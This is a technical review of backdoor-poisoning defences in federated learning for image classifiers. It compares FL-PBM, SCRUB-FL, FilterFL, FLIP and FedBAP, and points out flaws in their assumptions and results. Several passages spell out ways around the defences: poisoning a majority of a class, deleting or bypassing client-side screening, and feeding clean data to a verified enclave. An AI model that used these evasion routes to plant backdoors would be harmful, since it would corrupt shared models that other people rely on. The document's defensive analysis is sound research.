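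The baselines are also limited. Wang and colleagues had tested RDFL on handwriting and everyday objects, not on traffic signs. Wehbi and colleagues describe LPSF both as a way to prune a feed-forward network and as a filter for clients' updates, so it is unclear what they ran. Three months later, *SCRUB-FL*, by largely the same team, compared a different method with four better-known defences (FLAME, FLTrust, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse) but did not include FL-PBM. The two papers' results therefore do not show how FL-PBM would rank against those four.

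### When triggered images outnumber clean ones

FL-PBM assumes the larger cluster is clean, but its settings allow cases where that is wrong. The following calculation is based on those settings, and the paper does not report it.

A malicious client in the German non-IID test might have 200 stop signs and 100 speed-limit signs. If it adds the triangle to 70% of the stop signs and labels them "speed limit", its speed-limit class contains 140 triggered images and 100 clean ones. If the mixture model then separates them perfectly, the client keeps the 140 and discards the 100. The network trains on a speed-limit class made up entirely of triggered stop signs, which is worse than no screening.

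With the IID settings the rule works. Both classes have 150 images, so 70% gives 105 triggered images against 150 clean ones, and the client removes the right group. More generally, if the client poisons a share $p$ of $s$ source images and has $t$ clean target images, the rule fails when

$$p \cdot s > t$$

In the non-IID tests, class sizes differ by at most a factor of two, so the rule can fail only if the attacker poisons more than half of the source class.

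That limit also explains how FL-PBM could still reach an attack success rate near zero. If class sizes were drawn evenly and independently from 100 to 200, triggered images would outnumber clean ones on about 11% of malicious clients at the 70% setting, and on none at 50% or below. At the 11% rate, screening would fail on one or two of the 40 clients in a round with 12 malicious ones, perhaps too few to sustain the backdoor.

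Two other situations could be more common. First, an attacker might draw on several source classes. Adding triggers to 70% of the images in two classes of 150 gives 210 triggered images, more than the 150 clean images of the target class, even in the IID setting. Second, a client might have no clean images of the target class. A client with three to six of the ten classes, chosen at random, lacks the target class with a probability of 40 to 70%. Every image it labels "speed limit" is then triggered, and the mixture model can only separate triggered images from one another. The paper does not say whether its malicious clients could use a target label they did not otherwise hold.

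Chen, Carvalho and colleagues made the same assumption explicit in 2018, when they allowed the smaller cluster to count as poisoned only if the attacker cannot poison more than half of the class. They also proposed a test that does not depend on cluster size. They trained a second network without the doubtful cluster and used it to classify that cluster's images. Clean images should mostly keep their label, while poisoned ones should mostly be assigned to their source class. For each cluster, they divided the number of images that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones 3.5 or more, and they judged this the best of their three tests. However, they never tried it on a class with a poisoned majority, and training a second network requires a lot of computation for a phone.

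### The silhouette test

Most clients in the traffic-sign tests were honest, and only the silhouette test protects their data from needless deletion. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues split clean classes in two, the smaller part usually held 30 to 50% of the images. A client that deleted the smaller part of a clean class of 150 images would usually lose 45 to 75 of them.

A threshold of 0.9 guards against this very strictly. For two round clouds of equal spread in a plane, an average score of 0.9 requires centres about 18 standard deviations apart. Photographs taken in different light and from different angles would rarely form groups that tight. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues worked in ten dimensions, which tends to lower the score. Their poisoned classes scored only 0.09 to 0.33, and their clean ones 0.07 to 0.11. They suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but said it might not be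 fully accurate.

Wehbi and colleagues do not say what the client does when a division fails the test. If it keeps the whole class, the triggered images go into training. If it deletes the smaller cluster anyway, the test serves no purpose and honest clients lose clean data. Since the attack success rate fell almost to zero, either the clusters were far enough apart to pass or the client did something in the failed cases that the paper leaves out. The share of classes that passed, reported separately for honest and malicious clients, would show which explanation is right.

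A lower threshold can also flag clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) measured silhouette scores for sets of images with and without backdoor samples, and found that the two ranges overlapped, with many clean sets scoring higher than the contaminated ones. These backdoors arose in normally trained models, without deliberate poisoning, so they may be harder to separate than a stop sign among speed limit signs. But a clean class can also have two natural groups, such as signs photographed by day and at night, and a screener that works on pixel data has no trained network to reduce that difference.

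### Small datasets and comparison across clients

Clustering needs enough data points to show a pattern, and a single client may have too few. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on text in federated instruction tuning, where several organisations jointly train a language model to follow instructions. The organisations are contaminated clients, because malicious users have slipped poisoned examples into the data the organisations collect.

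In one test, GraCeFul, a clustering method built for centralised training, ran separately on ten clients with similar data, a tenth of it poisoned. It found between 47 and 79% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the trigger. In the worst case, the attack success rate fell only from 98.9% to 91.7%. On one client the method missed every poisoned example, and on another it flagged many clean ones. FL-PBM's results on the Belgian signs, with as few as 30 clean images in a class, show no similar failure. But they don't include detection rates, so it is unclear whether FL-PBM found the triggered images reliably on each client or whether averaging over many clients hid its misses.

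To address this, Zhao and colleagues have each client cluster its own examples and send the server the centre of its main group. The server then clusters these centres. This step is meant for clients on which poisoned examples dominate, and it assumes only that clean data dominates overall. They report that, across four datasets, the method identified 92 to 100% of poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

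The same step could repair FL-PBM's majority rule. In the example with 140 triggered stop signs, the centre of the larger "speed limit" cluster would look like an average stop sign, while other clients' centres would look like speed-limit signs. The client could then keep the smaller cluster. Each client's PCA has its own axes, so the clients would first need common axes. They would also have to send the server a summary of their images, which FL-PBM avoids by keeping the whole analysis on the device. Zhao and colleagues also assume that every client takes part honestly, so they did not test an attacker who could send a false centre.

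## The case for using flagged samples to clean the finished model

A client that deletes a suspicious image also loses evidence about the attack. In SCRUB-FL, a later method from the FL-PBM team, clients keep training on the images they flag. Each client also trains a small generative network to imitate its flagged images, and after the last round the server uses these networks to remove the backdoor from the finished model.

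Wehbi and colleagues argue that checks made before training fail against attackers who change their approach from round to round, because such checks rely on known attack patterns and filter the data only once. This is true of only some methods. FL-PBM needs no known patterns, and a server can update a detector library between rounds. The SCRUB-FL experiments include no attacker who changes triggers during training, so they don't test the objection.

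A better argument is that triggered images are easier to detect in a trained network's features than in their raw pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found the signal too weak in the pixels of CIFAR-10 images but detected it in the features of a trained network. Training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label, and a trigger predicts it very well. A check of this kind therefore needs a network that has already learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues then deleted the suspicious images and retrained from scratch, but in federated learning that could mean repeating hundreds of rounds. Cleaning the existing model would take much less work.

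The drawback is that the shared model keeps its backdoor until it is cleaned. SCRUB-FL does not change how the classifier learns, so anyone who uses the model during training has no protection.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues run all training images with the same label through the network and record the features $R(x_i)$ of each image, a list of numbers from one of the later layers. They subtract the class average $\bar R$ and find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most. The score of an image is its squared position along that direction:

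$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If a small group of triggered images lies far from the rest, it produces much of the variation, so $v$ points roughly towards the group and its members get high scores. For example, adding triggered images of planes labeled "bird" to the real bird images raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

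In a class of 5,000 images, 250 poisoned ones were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining brought the network's error on triggered images to within 1% of the error of a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the class be poisoned, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average features of the clean and the poisoned images, and let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The scores separate the groups reliably if

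$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% poisoned images, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The constant 6 is loose, so the method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why light poisoning is harder to find.

Some attacks leave almost no distance between poisoned and clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method could flag up to 135 images, and the defender knew which class to search. It still caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target class, and almost half in the best case.

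### How SCRUB-FL uses the flagged images

SCRUB-FL combines spectral signatures with the activation clustering of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. In each round, the client trains the classifier on all its images, including any triggered ones.
2. It computes a spectral score for each image and flags those more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. It also splits each class in two by k-means on the activations and flags the smaller cluster. An image counts as suspicious if either method flags it.
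3. The client trains a generative adversarial network on the suspicious images, so that its generator learns to produce similar ones. Wehbi and colleagues chose a variant called WGAN-GP because it trains stably on small datasets.
4. The client sends the classifier and the generator to the server and discards the network that spots fakes.
5. The server averages the classifiers in the usual way. It averages the generators with equal weights, however many images each client flagged.
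6. After the last round, the server draws 1,000 synthetic images from the averaged generator and trains the classifier for ten more epochs to stop recognising them.

The original method by Tran and colleagues squares the projection, but the step 2 formula in SCRUB-FL does not. This could matter because the direction of greatest variation has no natural sign ($v$ and $-v$ describe it equally well). If the computation returns the vector that points away from the triggered images, those images get strongly negative scores and the threshold misses them. The published equations don't correct for this, though the code may.

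The last step is a form of machine unlearning, which removes something a model has learned without training it again from the beginning. It minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}, \qquad \lambda_u = 3$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{|X_g|}\sum_{x\in X_g} H\big(f(x),u\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X_{\text{ref}}} H\big(f(x),y\big)$$

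Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, $X_g$ is the set of synthetic images, and $X_{\text{ref}}$ is a set of clean images with correct labels $y$. The target $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the output moves away from its target. With ten classes, the forgetting loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the output is 10% for each class, and rises to 4.15 when the output is 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. The factor of 3 keeps the preservation loss from outweighing the forgetting loss.

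The server targets a uniform output because the right label for a synthetic image is unknown. Unlearning also keeps every neuron, whereas pruning deletes some. Wehbi and colleagues argue that neurons which respond to a trigger often help to recognise ordinary images too.

### Results with up to 40% malicious clients

The experiments simulated 100 clients with non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5) and selected 20 of them per round, for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on GTSRB. Between 20 and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned 30% of its data with pixel patches. The experiments covered three attacks: one trigger with one target class, several triggers with a target class each, and several triggers that work only together.

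The table compares SCRUB-FL with two defences that act during aggregation and two that act on the finished model. FLAME limits the size of updates and adds noise, and FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from clean data. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then trains the model further. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a small trigger for each class and unlearns it. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three attacks and three shares of malicious clients.

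| Method | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, GTSRB | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.39 | 99.08 | 81.67 | 96.18 |
| FLAME | 67.94 | 47.22 | 56.96 | 65.21 |
| FLTrust | 68.43 | 54.78 | 65.16 | 70.87 |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.67 | 9.78 | 72.65 | 42.43 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.70 | 8.62 | 66.98 | 37.26 |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.04 | 3.88 | 77.88 | 91.23 |

The attack success rate "as low as 3.88%" and the accuracy of over 91% in the abstract are averages for GTSRB, not the best results. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 3.44% to 5.08% over the nine conditions, and this narrow range under such different attacks is the strongest evidence for the method. The highest rate came with 40% malicious clients and triggers that work only in combination. The lowest clean accuracy was 74.52%, for the same attack with 20% malicious clients.

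Compared with no defence, the cleaning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on GTSRB. Even a model without a backdoor puts a few triggered images in the target class by mistake. *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports this rate as 2.51% on CIFAR-10 and 0.20% on GTSRB, in a different test with the same α and no attack. The 4% on CIFAR-10 may therefore be mostly ordinary error, while the 3.88% on GTSRB is probably due in part to what remains of the backdoor.

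Despite the low rates, the cleaned model may still misclassify a triggered stop sign, because the forgetting loss trains it to give uncertain predictions for triggered images. Wehbi and colleagues don't report its accuracy on them.

The advantage over the other defences is less certain. FLAME kept only 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, but Yang and colleagues measured 82% for it at the same α, with 10% malicious clients. Such results can vary widely with the settings. In their benchmark, Dao and colleagues found that several popular defences performed worse than their designers had reported.

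### What the clients flag

The experimental settings suggest that clients often flag the wrong images. A client with 500 CIFAR-10 images averages about 50 from the target class. If it poisons 30% of its data for a single target, it adds 150 triggered images to that class. The triggered images then make up three quarters of the class, so the client flags the smaller cluster, which contains the clean images.

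The spectral rule fails in the same way. If both groups are compact, the clean images, which make up a quarter of the class, lie about 1.7 standard deviations from the class average, and the triggered images lie only 0.6 on the other side, so only clean images can exceed the threshold of 1.5. Triggered images are the minority only on clients whose target class makes up more than 30% of their data. Such clients should be even rarer with the 43 classes of GTSRB. Attacks with several targets spread the triggered images over more classes, which helps the detectors.

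Honest clients also flag clean images, because SCRUB-FL always flags the smaller cluster and uses none of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' tests for whether a split is meaningful. Honest clients make up 60 to 80% of the total. If their smaller clusters are as large as those Chen, Carvalho and colleagues usually found in clean classes, they train their generators on a third or more of their clean images.

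The attack success rate still fell to about 4%, perhaps because the generators learn enough about the trigger from the clients on which detection works. But the drop might also be unrelated to the flagged images, since the preservation loss trains the model further on clean data. Fine-Pruning combines such training with pruning, and it reached an attack success rate of 8.67% on CIFAR-10 without any information from the clients.

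Wehbi and colleagues ran ablation tests, switching off one part of the detection at a time, but the results cannot settle this question. The averages below come from their nine conditions on CIFAR-10.

| Detection | Clean accuracy, average (range) | ASR, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 77.9 (74.5–79.8) | 4.0 (3.4–5.1) |
| Spectral signatures only | 77.0 (68.5–80.2) | 5.3 (3.9–9.3) |
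| Activation clustering only | 70.7 (63.0–78.2) | 5.8 (2.4–9.8) |

The backdoor mostly disappeared whichever of the two detectors the clients used. A more informative test would use neither detector, for example by training the generators on randomly chosen images, or would leave out the forgetting loss. If the attack success rate stayed near 4%, the flagging would be unnecessary.

The text and the table also give different accuracies for one condition, the single-target attack with 40% malicious clients. For clustering alone, the text gives 38.08% and the table 69.08%. For the full method, the text gives 68.96% and the table 76.96%. The table's figures are probably correct, because averaging them produces the published averages.

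### Whether useful knowledge disappears too

If a generator imitates clean images, the forgetting loss makes the classifier less certain about them. This fits the loss of 4 to 5 points of accuracy and the poor accuracy with clustering alone, which flags many clean images. But accuracy was 7 points higher with both methods, which together flag every image that clustering flags and some more. Wehbi and colleagues suggest that clustering alone gives the generator a noisier picture of the trigger. Results with clustering alone vary widely, which suggests that chance may also play a part, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs.

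Average accuracy could hide larger losses in rare classes. The server uses 500 clean, labelled images to preserve what the model has already learned, which is about 50 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 12 for GTSRB. If many clients flagged ordinary photographs of a rare sign, a dozen or fewer clean images would do little to preserve accuracy on it. Clients could reduce this risk by first applying one of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' tests and leaving out classes that appear clean.

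The 500 clean reference images also weaken one of the method's selling points. Wehbi and colleagues criticise other defences for needing clean data at the server, and say they aim for a defence that needs none. Elsewhere they claim only that it needs no large clean dataset, which is more accurate. In the experiments the reference images came from the test set, so they matched the test conditions perfectly, as a server's own photographs rarely would. If the accuracy figures include these images, the figures are too high by at most 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on GTSRB.

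### Costs and privacy

The extra work for clients may be larger than Wehbi and colleagues suggest. They describe it as small because the generator trains only on the suspicious images. But it trains for 20 epochs in each round, so if a client flags 30 to 50% of its images, that equals 6 to 10 passes over its whole dataset, compared with 10 for the classifier. The generator is a smaller network, so each pass probably takes less computation, but the paper contains no running times. Since the server uses only the final generator, clients could perhaps start this work near the end of training.

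Wehbi and colleagues also state that SCRUB-FL strictly preserves privacy, because a generator's parameters describe the distribution of the suspicious images and not individual samples. They do not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. A generator trained on very few images can reproduce them almost exactly. Images that differ from the rest of a client's collection may also be the most revealing. A hospital's only scan of a rare disease could easily be in the suspicious set.

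The server receives each client's generator before averaging, so a curious server could draw images from any of them. Averaging over 20 clients would blur individual contributions, and secure aggregation could hide the separate generators, since SCRUB-FL needs only the averages. But the averaged generator may still reproduce features that several clients share, and it must reproduce some of them to capture the trigger. According to the published algorithm, the server also sends the averaged generator back to all clients in each round, so any participant, including an attacker, could sample from it.

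A direct test would train the generators on known images and measure how closely their output matches individual images, before and after averaging. Adding noise to the generators would limit the leakage, but it might blur a small or faint trigger before the noise is strong enough to do so.

### FilterFL, in which the server generates the samples itself

The server can also search for the trigger in the models it receives, without asking clients to flag anything. *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this in every round and keeps suspicious models out of the shared one. SCRUB-FL relies on attackers following the protocol, while FilterFL allows for attackers who fully control their clients.

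The method relies on the observation that networks learn triggers faster than ordinary features. The server first averages all the client models provisionally. For each class $c$, it then trains a generator to produce an image $x$ that the previous model $G_{\text{old}}$ cannot classify but the provisional model $G_{\text{new}}$ confidently assigns to $c$. The generator minimises

$$\gamma\,\text{std}\big(G_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + (1-\gamma)\big(1-G_{\text{new}}(x)_c\big)$$

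where std is the standard deviation of the class probabilities and $\gamma$ balances the two parts. If the old model gives each of ten classes 10% and the new one gives class $c$ 95%, the two parts are 0 and 0.05. Such an image shows what the model has just learned about the class.

Most of this new knowledge is harmless, so a second generator searches for patterns that behave like triggers. Adding the pattern to images of other classes should move them into class $c$, and subtracting it from the image of class $c$ should move that image out. Finally, the server runs each client's model on the pattern, excludes any model that assigns it to class $c$ with high confidence, and averages the rest.

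In the 2023 version, with 10% malicious clients and α = 0.5, Yang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 2.48% on CIFAR-10 and 0.14% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of training without an attack. On MNIST, the attack success rate was only 0.85% even with 80% malicious clients, though accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.8% because few honest models remained. These results look better than those of SCRUB-FL, but the attacks and settings differ, and neither team tested the other's method.

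The second generator was essential on uneven data. Without it, the attack success rate on GTSRB rose from 0.14% to 41.6% at α = 0.5, and from 0.48% to 89.7% at α = 0.1. On IID data the attack still failed without it, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.5% because the server wrongly excluded honest models. SCRUB-FL has no comparable step, and its generator imitates whatever looked unusual on the clients, whether or not it can change a classification. The server could test the synthetic images in the same way, by adding them to its reference images, and unlearn only those that cause the model to assign many different images to one class.

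Like Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues' model classifier, FilterFL conflicts with secure aggregation and treats contaminated clients crudely. It also assumes that the previous shared model is clean. If a backdoor gets through in one round, the old model already responds to the trigger in the next, so the trigger no longer counts as the new knowledge that the generator is meant to find. A final cleaning step would still be useful in that case.

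## The case for not relying on input checks when an attacker controls its client

FilterFL does not screen the clients' images, because an attacker who controls a client also controls any program that checks its images. Sceptics see this as a problem for input screening in general. A client sends back the same kind of list of weights whether or not it has screened its data, and the server cannot tell from the list which images were used in training. The server therefore has to trust the clients to run the check, including any that an attacker controls.

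### Three ways around the check

The owner of a fully malicious client can get past screening in at least three ways.

- The owner can delete the screening step from the training software and train on the poisoned images.
- The owner can let the check run, then change the data. If it sets aside 30 of 600 images, the owner puts those 30 back before training starts.
- The owner can alter the update itself, as in model replacement. The device then needs no triggered images at the time of the check.

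Screening by the other clients doesn't help. In this scenario the honest clients hold no triggered images, so screening their data can only remove clean images by mistake, which leaves the backdoor as strong as before. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, screening by every participant except the 8 that the attacker fully controlled would not have stopped the backdoor.

### What screening can do for each kind of client

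The objection does not apply to contaminated clients, whose owners want the check to work and have no reason to tamper with it. Nobody therefore has to prove that the check ran, and how much it helps depends only on how well it detects triggers. The organisations in ProtegoFed, whose users slip poisoned examples into the data, are in this position. One exception is malware that both plants the images and takes over the training software, because the client is then fully malicious even if its owner is honest.

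Some attackers are protocol-compliant, meaning they run the program designed to stop them, because they cannot change it. For example, a driver can put stickers on road signs and photograph them without being able to modify the car's software, and a hospital employee may be able to add files to an archive but not change the training code. Screening is useful against such attackers, although they can still choose their images to try to evade the check. The SCRUB-FL experiments all assume this kind of attacker.

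Screening by itself achieves nothing against a fully malicious client, and a method that acts on the results can do harm. In SCRUB-FL, for example, such a client could train its generator on clean photographs of a rare sign, and the server might then train the shared model to forget that sign.

### Running the check in trusted hardware

Supporters of screening have a reply, which is to take the check out of the owner's hands. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, often called an enclave. It isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone are two examples. The hardware can also prove to someone else which program it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. For a screening program, it would work roughly like this:

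1. The server sends the client the program and a random number that it has not used before.
2. The client's processor loads the program into the enclave and computes a fingerprint of the code.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the owner cannot read.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it sent. If the owner changed the code, the fingerprints differ.

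The proof covers the code that runs in the enclave but not the data the enclave receives. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) build their *CrowdGuard* defence on trusted execution environments (TEEs), but warn that a malicious client can still feed manipulated data to an enclave whose code the server has verified. In screening, the client's owner can therefore give the enclave 600 clean photographs, obtain a valid proof that the check ran, and train on 600 different images outside the enclave.

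To close this gap, the client would also have to train inside the enclave, and the hardware would have to sign the finished update. The owner could then no longer swap the images between the check and training, or change the weights afterwards. A fully malicious client would in effect become a protocol-compliant attacker that could still choose its images. The enclave would report the number of training examples correctly, but the owner could inflate that number by duplicating images.

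CrowdGuard supports training in an enclave but doesn't require it, and Rieger and colleagues give the extra computation as a reason against it. They measured an easier task, in which a client runs 20 finished models on its images and analyses the results. This took 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave, 18.1 seconds on the same processor without one, and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. Attestation took only 0.1 seconds. Most of the difference came from the model predictions, which took 19.7 seconds in the enclave, 10.5 outside it and 4.8 on the graphics card. Training would take longer because it also needs a backward pass for every batch and usually several passes over the data.

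These tests ran on a server with 128 GB of protected memory, so they provide little evidence about phones. Many phones contain TrustZone, but their makers restrict who may run programs in it. Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind hospitals and similar institutions, which can reasonably be assumed to have suitable machines.

They also exclude attacks on the hardware. Researchers have extracted data and cryptographic keys from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing. An owner who obtained the signing key could forge the proof. This matters more here than in a rented data centre, because the attacker owns the device and can work on it at home for as long as they like.

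FL-PBM is meant to rely on this hardware, but the algorithm and experimental set-up that Wehbi and colleagues describe include no enclave. Their evaluation measures clean accuracy and attack success rate, but not running time or memory. The malicious clients in the tests ran the check because the simulation ran it for them. The description also places only the mitigation in the TEE, so if local training takes place outside it, the owner can still swap the images after the check.

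### Hardening the model on honest clients

Another group of researchers asks the honest clients to do extra hardening work instead of trying to control the attacker's client. The server can't verify this work either, but it doesn't need to, because a malicious client that skips the hardening step only fails to contribute to a defence that others provide. Skipping a screening step would let that client get its poison into the model.

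The best-known method of this kind comes from Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*. To reconstruct a likely trigger from the shared model, an honest client looks for a mask $m$, which says how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern $\delta$ to cover it with:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

It adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(x'),\,y_t\big) + \alpha\,\|m\|$$

Here $M$ is the shared model, the first term is small if the model assigns the altered images to class $t$, and $\|m\|$ is the total size of the mask. Suppose that covering 12 pixels turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, while every other change of class requires covering at least 80 pixels. Those 12 pixels are probably close to a real trigger. The client doesn't need any triggered images for this search, because the model has already learned the trigger from the attacker.

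With ten classes there are 90 possible changes from one class to another, and with 43 there are 1,806, too many to search in every round. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with one search per target class, use it to estimate the distances between classes, and store the estimates on the client. Later searches focus on pairs with large distances, which they think have the most potential for hardening. If a client has more than five images of both classes in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise, it searches only in the direction for which it has images.

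The client then trains on its own images with and without the reconstructed triggers, always using the correct labels. A stop sign with the 12 pixels covered is still labeled a stop sign, so the honest updates work against the attacker's.

After training, whoever uses the model also rejects predictions with confidence below a threshold, which is 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. This catches triggered images in the many cases where hardening lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer.

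### What FLIP achieves

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with 100 clients and non-IID data (α = 0.5). The server picked 10 clients in every round, 4 of them malicious. The attackers waited until the model had converged, then took part in each round. Zhang and colleagues say that attackers may do anything as long as they follow the federated learning protocol, by which they mean only the communication with the server. The attackers may, for example, scale up their weights, so they are fully malicious in the sense used here.

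The table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent, and shows what each part of the defence contributes.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 80.4 | 84.7 / 77.8 |
| Rejection only | 51.8 / 96.9 | 98.5 / 79.7 | 83.1 / 72.9 |
| Hardening only | 22.4 / 97.2 | 30.7 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 75.3 |
| FLIP (both) | 1.9 / 96.6 | 17.7 / 73.0 | 22.9 / 71.3 |

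On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still works on more than half of the triggered images after hardening alone. The low figures in the last row therefore require the model to sometimes decline to answer, which users must be able to accept. This may be fine for sorting photographs, but a self-driving car has to act when it detects a road sign. Raising the threshold to 0.7 on MNIST reduced the attack success rate further, to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 88.9%.

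The nine other defences in the comparison filter or average updates more cautiously, and most left attack success rates above 60%. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, had lower attack success rates than FLIP on MNIST (0.1%) and CIFAR-10 (18.8%), but the model it produced was only 40% accurate on CIFAR-10. Against attackers who took part in a single round, most of these defences worked about as well as FLIP.

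For hardening to work, the reconstructed trigger has to resemble the real one. In a single-round attack on CIFAR-10 that succeeded 80.5% of the time without a defense, hardening with random patterns had no effect. Hardening with FLIP's reconstructed triggers reduced the success rate to 7.8%, and hardening with the attacker's actual trigger reduced it to 2.6%.

FLIP is also a "provable" defence according to its title, but the proof covers less than the word suggests. It treats a model with a single layer, one honest client and one malicious client. Let $v_t$ be the amount by which the defence changes the model's score for class $t$ on some image, and let $y$ be the label used to compute the loss. The change in the loss then lies between two bounds:

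$$\min_t v_t - v_y \;\le\; L' - L \;\le\; \max_t v_t - v_y$$

For a triggered image, $y$ is the attacker's target class, and the defender wants the loss to rise. If the defence changes the target's score by −2 and the scores of two other classes by 0 and +1, the loss rises by between 0 and 3. Zhang and colleagues show that the lower bound is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. But the lower bound can never be above zero, because it is a minimum over all classes, including $y$. The condition therefore guarantees that the defence doesn't lower the loss on triggered images, but not that it reduces attack success by any particular amount. An honest client also can't check whether the condition holds, because it doesn't know the real trigger.

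Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches and leave other kinds of trigger to future work. They also tested attackers who know the method, reconstruct the same triggers as the honest clients and use them for poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 14%, but clean accuracy dropped from 71% to 60%, so such an attacker can at least damage the model.

### Patching at the end of training

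In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024), clients search for triggers in every round but use them only once, after the last round. For each class, a client picks the target class that the model can most easily be made to mistake it for and refines one small trigger for that pair, so ten classes need ten triggers instead of 90. At the end, the client adds the triggers to its own images and trains the model further on these and on clean images, all with correct labels.

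The delay saves computation and keeps the triggers private. An attacker who could see which weak spots the honest clients repair would target the others. As with SCRUB-FL, the drawback is that the shared model keeps its backdoor throughout training.

Molina-Coronado tested the method with 40% malicious clients against three attacks: model replacement, a distributed trigger, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes. The non-IID tests used 20 clients and gave these results, in per cent:

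| Attack | MNIST, ASR without defence | MNIST, ASR with patching | Fashion-MNIST, ASR without defence | Fashion-MNIST, ASR with patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 99.1 | 6.4 | 98.4 | 0.4 |
| Distributed trigger | 99.2 | 4.2 | 98.8 | 0.2 |
| Neurotoxin | 83.6 | 0 | 56.4 | 0.4 |

Clean accuracy with patching was between 95.4 and 96.4% on MNIST and between 83.3 and 86.7% on Fashion-MNIST, at most about 2.5 points below undefended training under the same attack. The paper's conclusion gives the attack success rate as below 3%, but it was not that low in the first two MNIST results or for model replacement on IID Fashion-MNIST (3.9%). The other five defences still did much worse on non-IID data. LFighter, which groups updates into two clusters, stopped all three attacks completely on IID data, but model replacement and the distributed trigger succeeded 98 to 99% of the time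 on non-IID data.

Both datasets consist of small greyscale images, and the comparison doesn't include FLIP, the most similar method. The paper is also unclear about whether the server averages the clients' patched copies in the last step. If it does, malicious clients can submit the backdoor again. If each client keeps its own patched copy instead, the attackers have no further influence on that copy.

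### FedBAP and the difficulty of trusting reports

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own hardening method with FLIP, using 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 network, FLIP held the average attack success rate to 4.4% when the trigger was a fixed patch, but the rate was 100% against A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training. FedBAP's rates were 1.6% and 2.4% respectively. These figures come from a competitor of FLIP, but they are consistent with the statement by FLIP's designers that they considered only fixed patches.

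FedBAP begins halfway through training, at round 100 of 200. Each client looks for the smallest mask that activates a backdoor, as in FLIP. The server averages the masks from all clients and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5. Each client then designs its own pattern for that area to disturb the network's internal features as much as possible. It trains on images with the pattern and correct labels. Yan and colleagues call the resulting changes benign adversarial perturbations. The clients also report their loss on these images. When the average loss falls, which suggests that the perturbations are losing their effect, the server makes them stronger.

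Two of these steps use numbers that malicious clients can falsify. Suppose 40% of the clients are malicious and submit empty masks. If 80% of the honest clients find a trigger pixel, its average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the server drops it. Malicious clients could also report very high losses, so that the server never increases the strength. This second weakness could be serious, because the average attack success rate was 97.3% without the automatic adjustment and 1.6% with it.

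FedBAP also kept attack success rates below 6% in tests with up to 40% malicious clients. For these tests, however, Yan and colleagues set the adjustment step size to 1.5 or 3, depending on the attack, instead of the usual 1. With A3FL and 40% malicious clients, the backdoor tended to return at any step size below 3, while a step size of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. A server that doesn't know which attack it faces can't choose the step size this way.

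### Inspecting models instead of images

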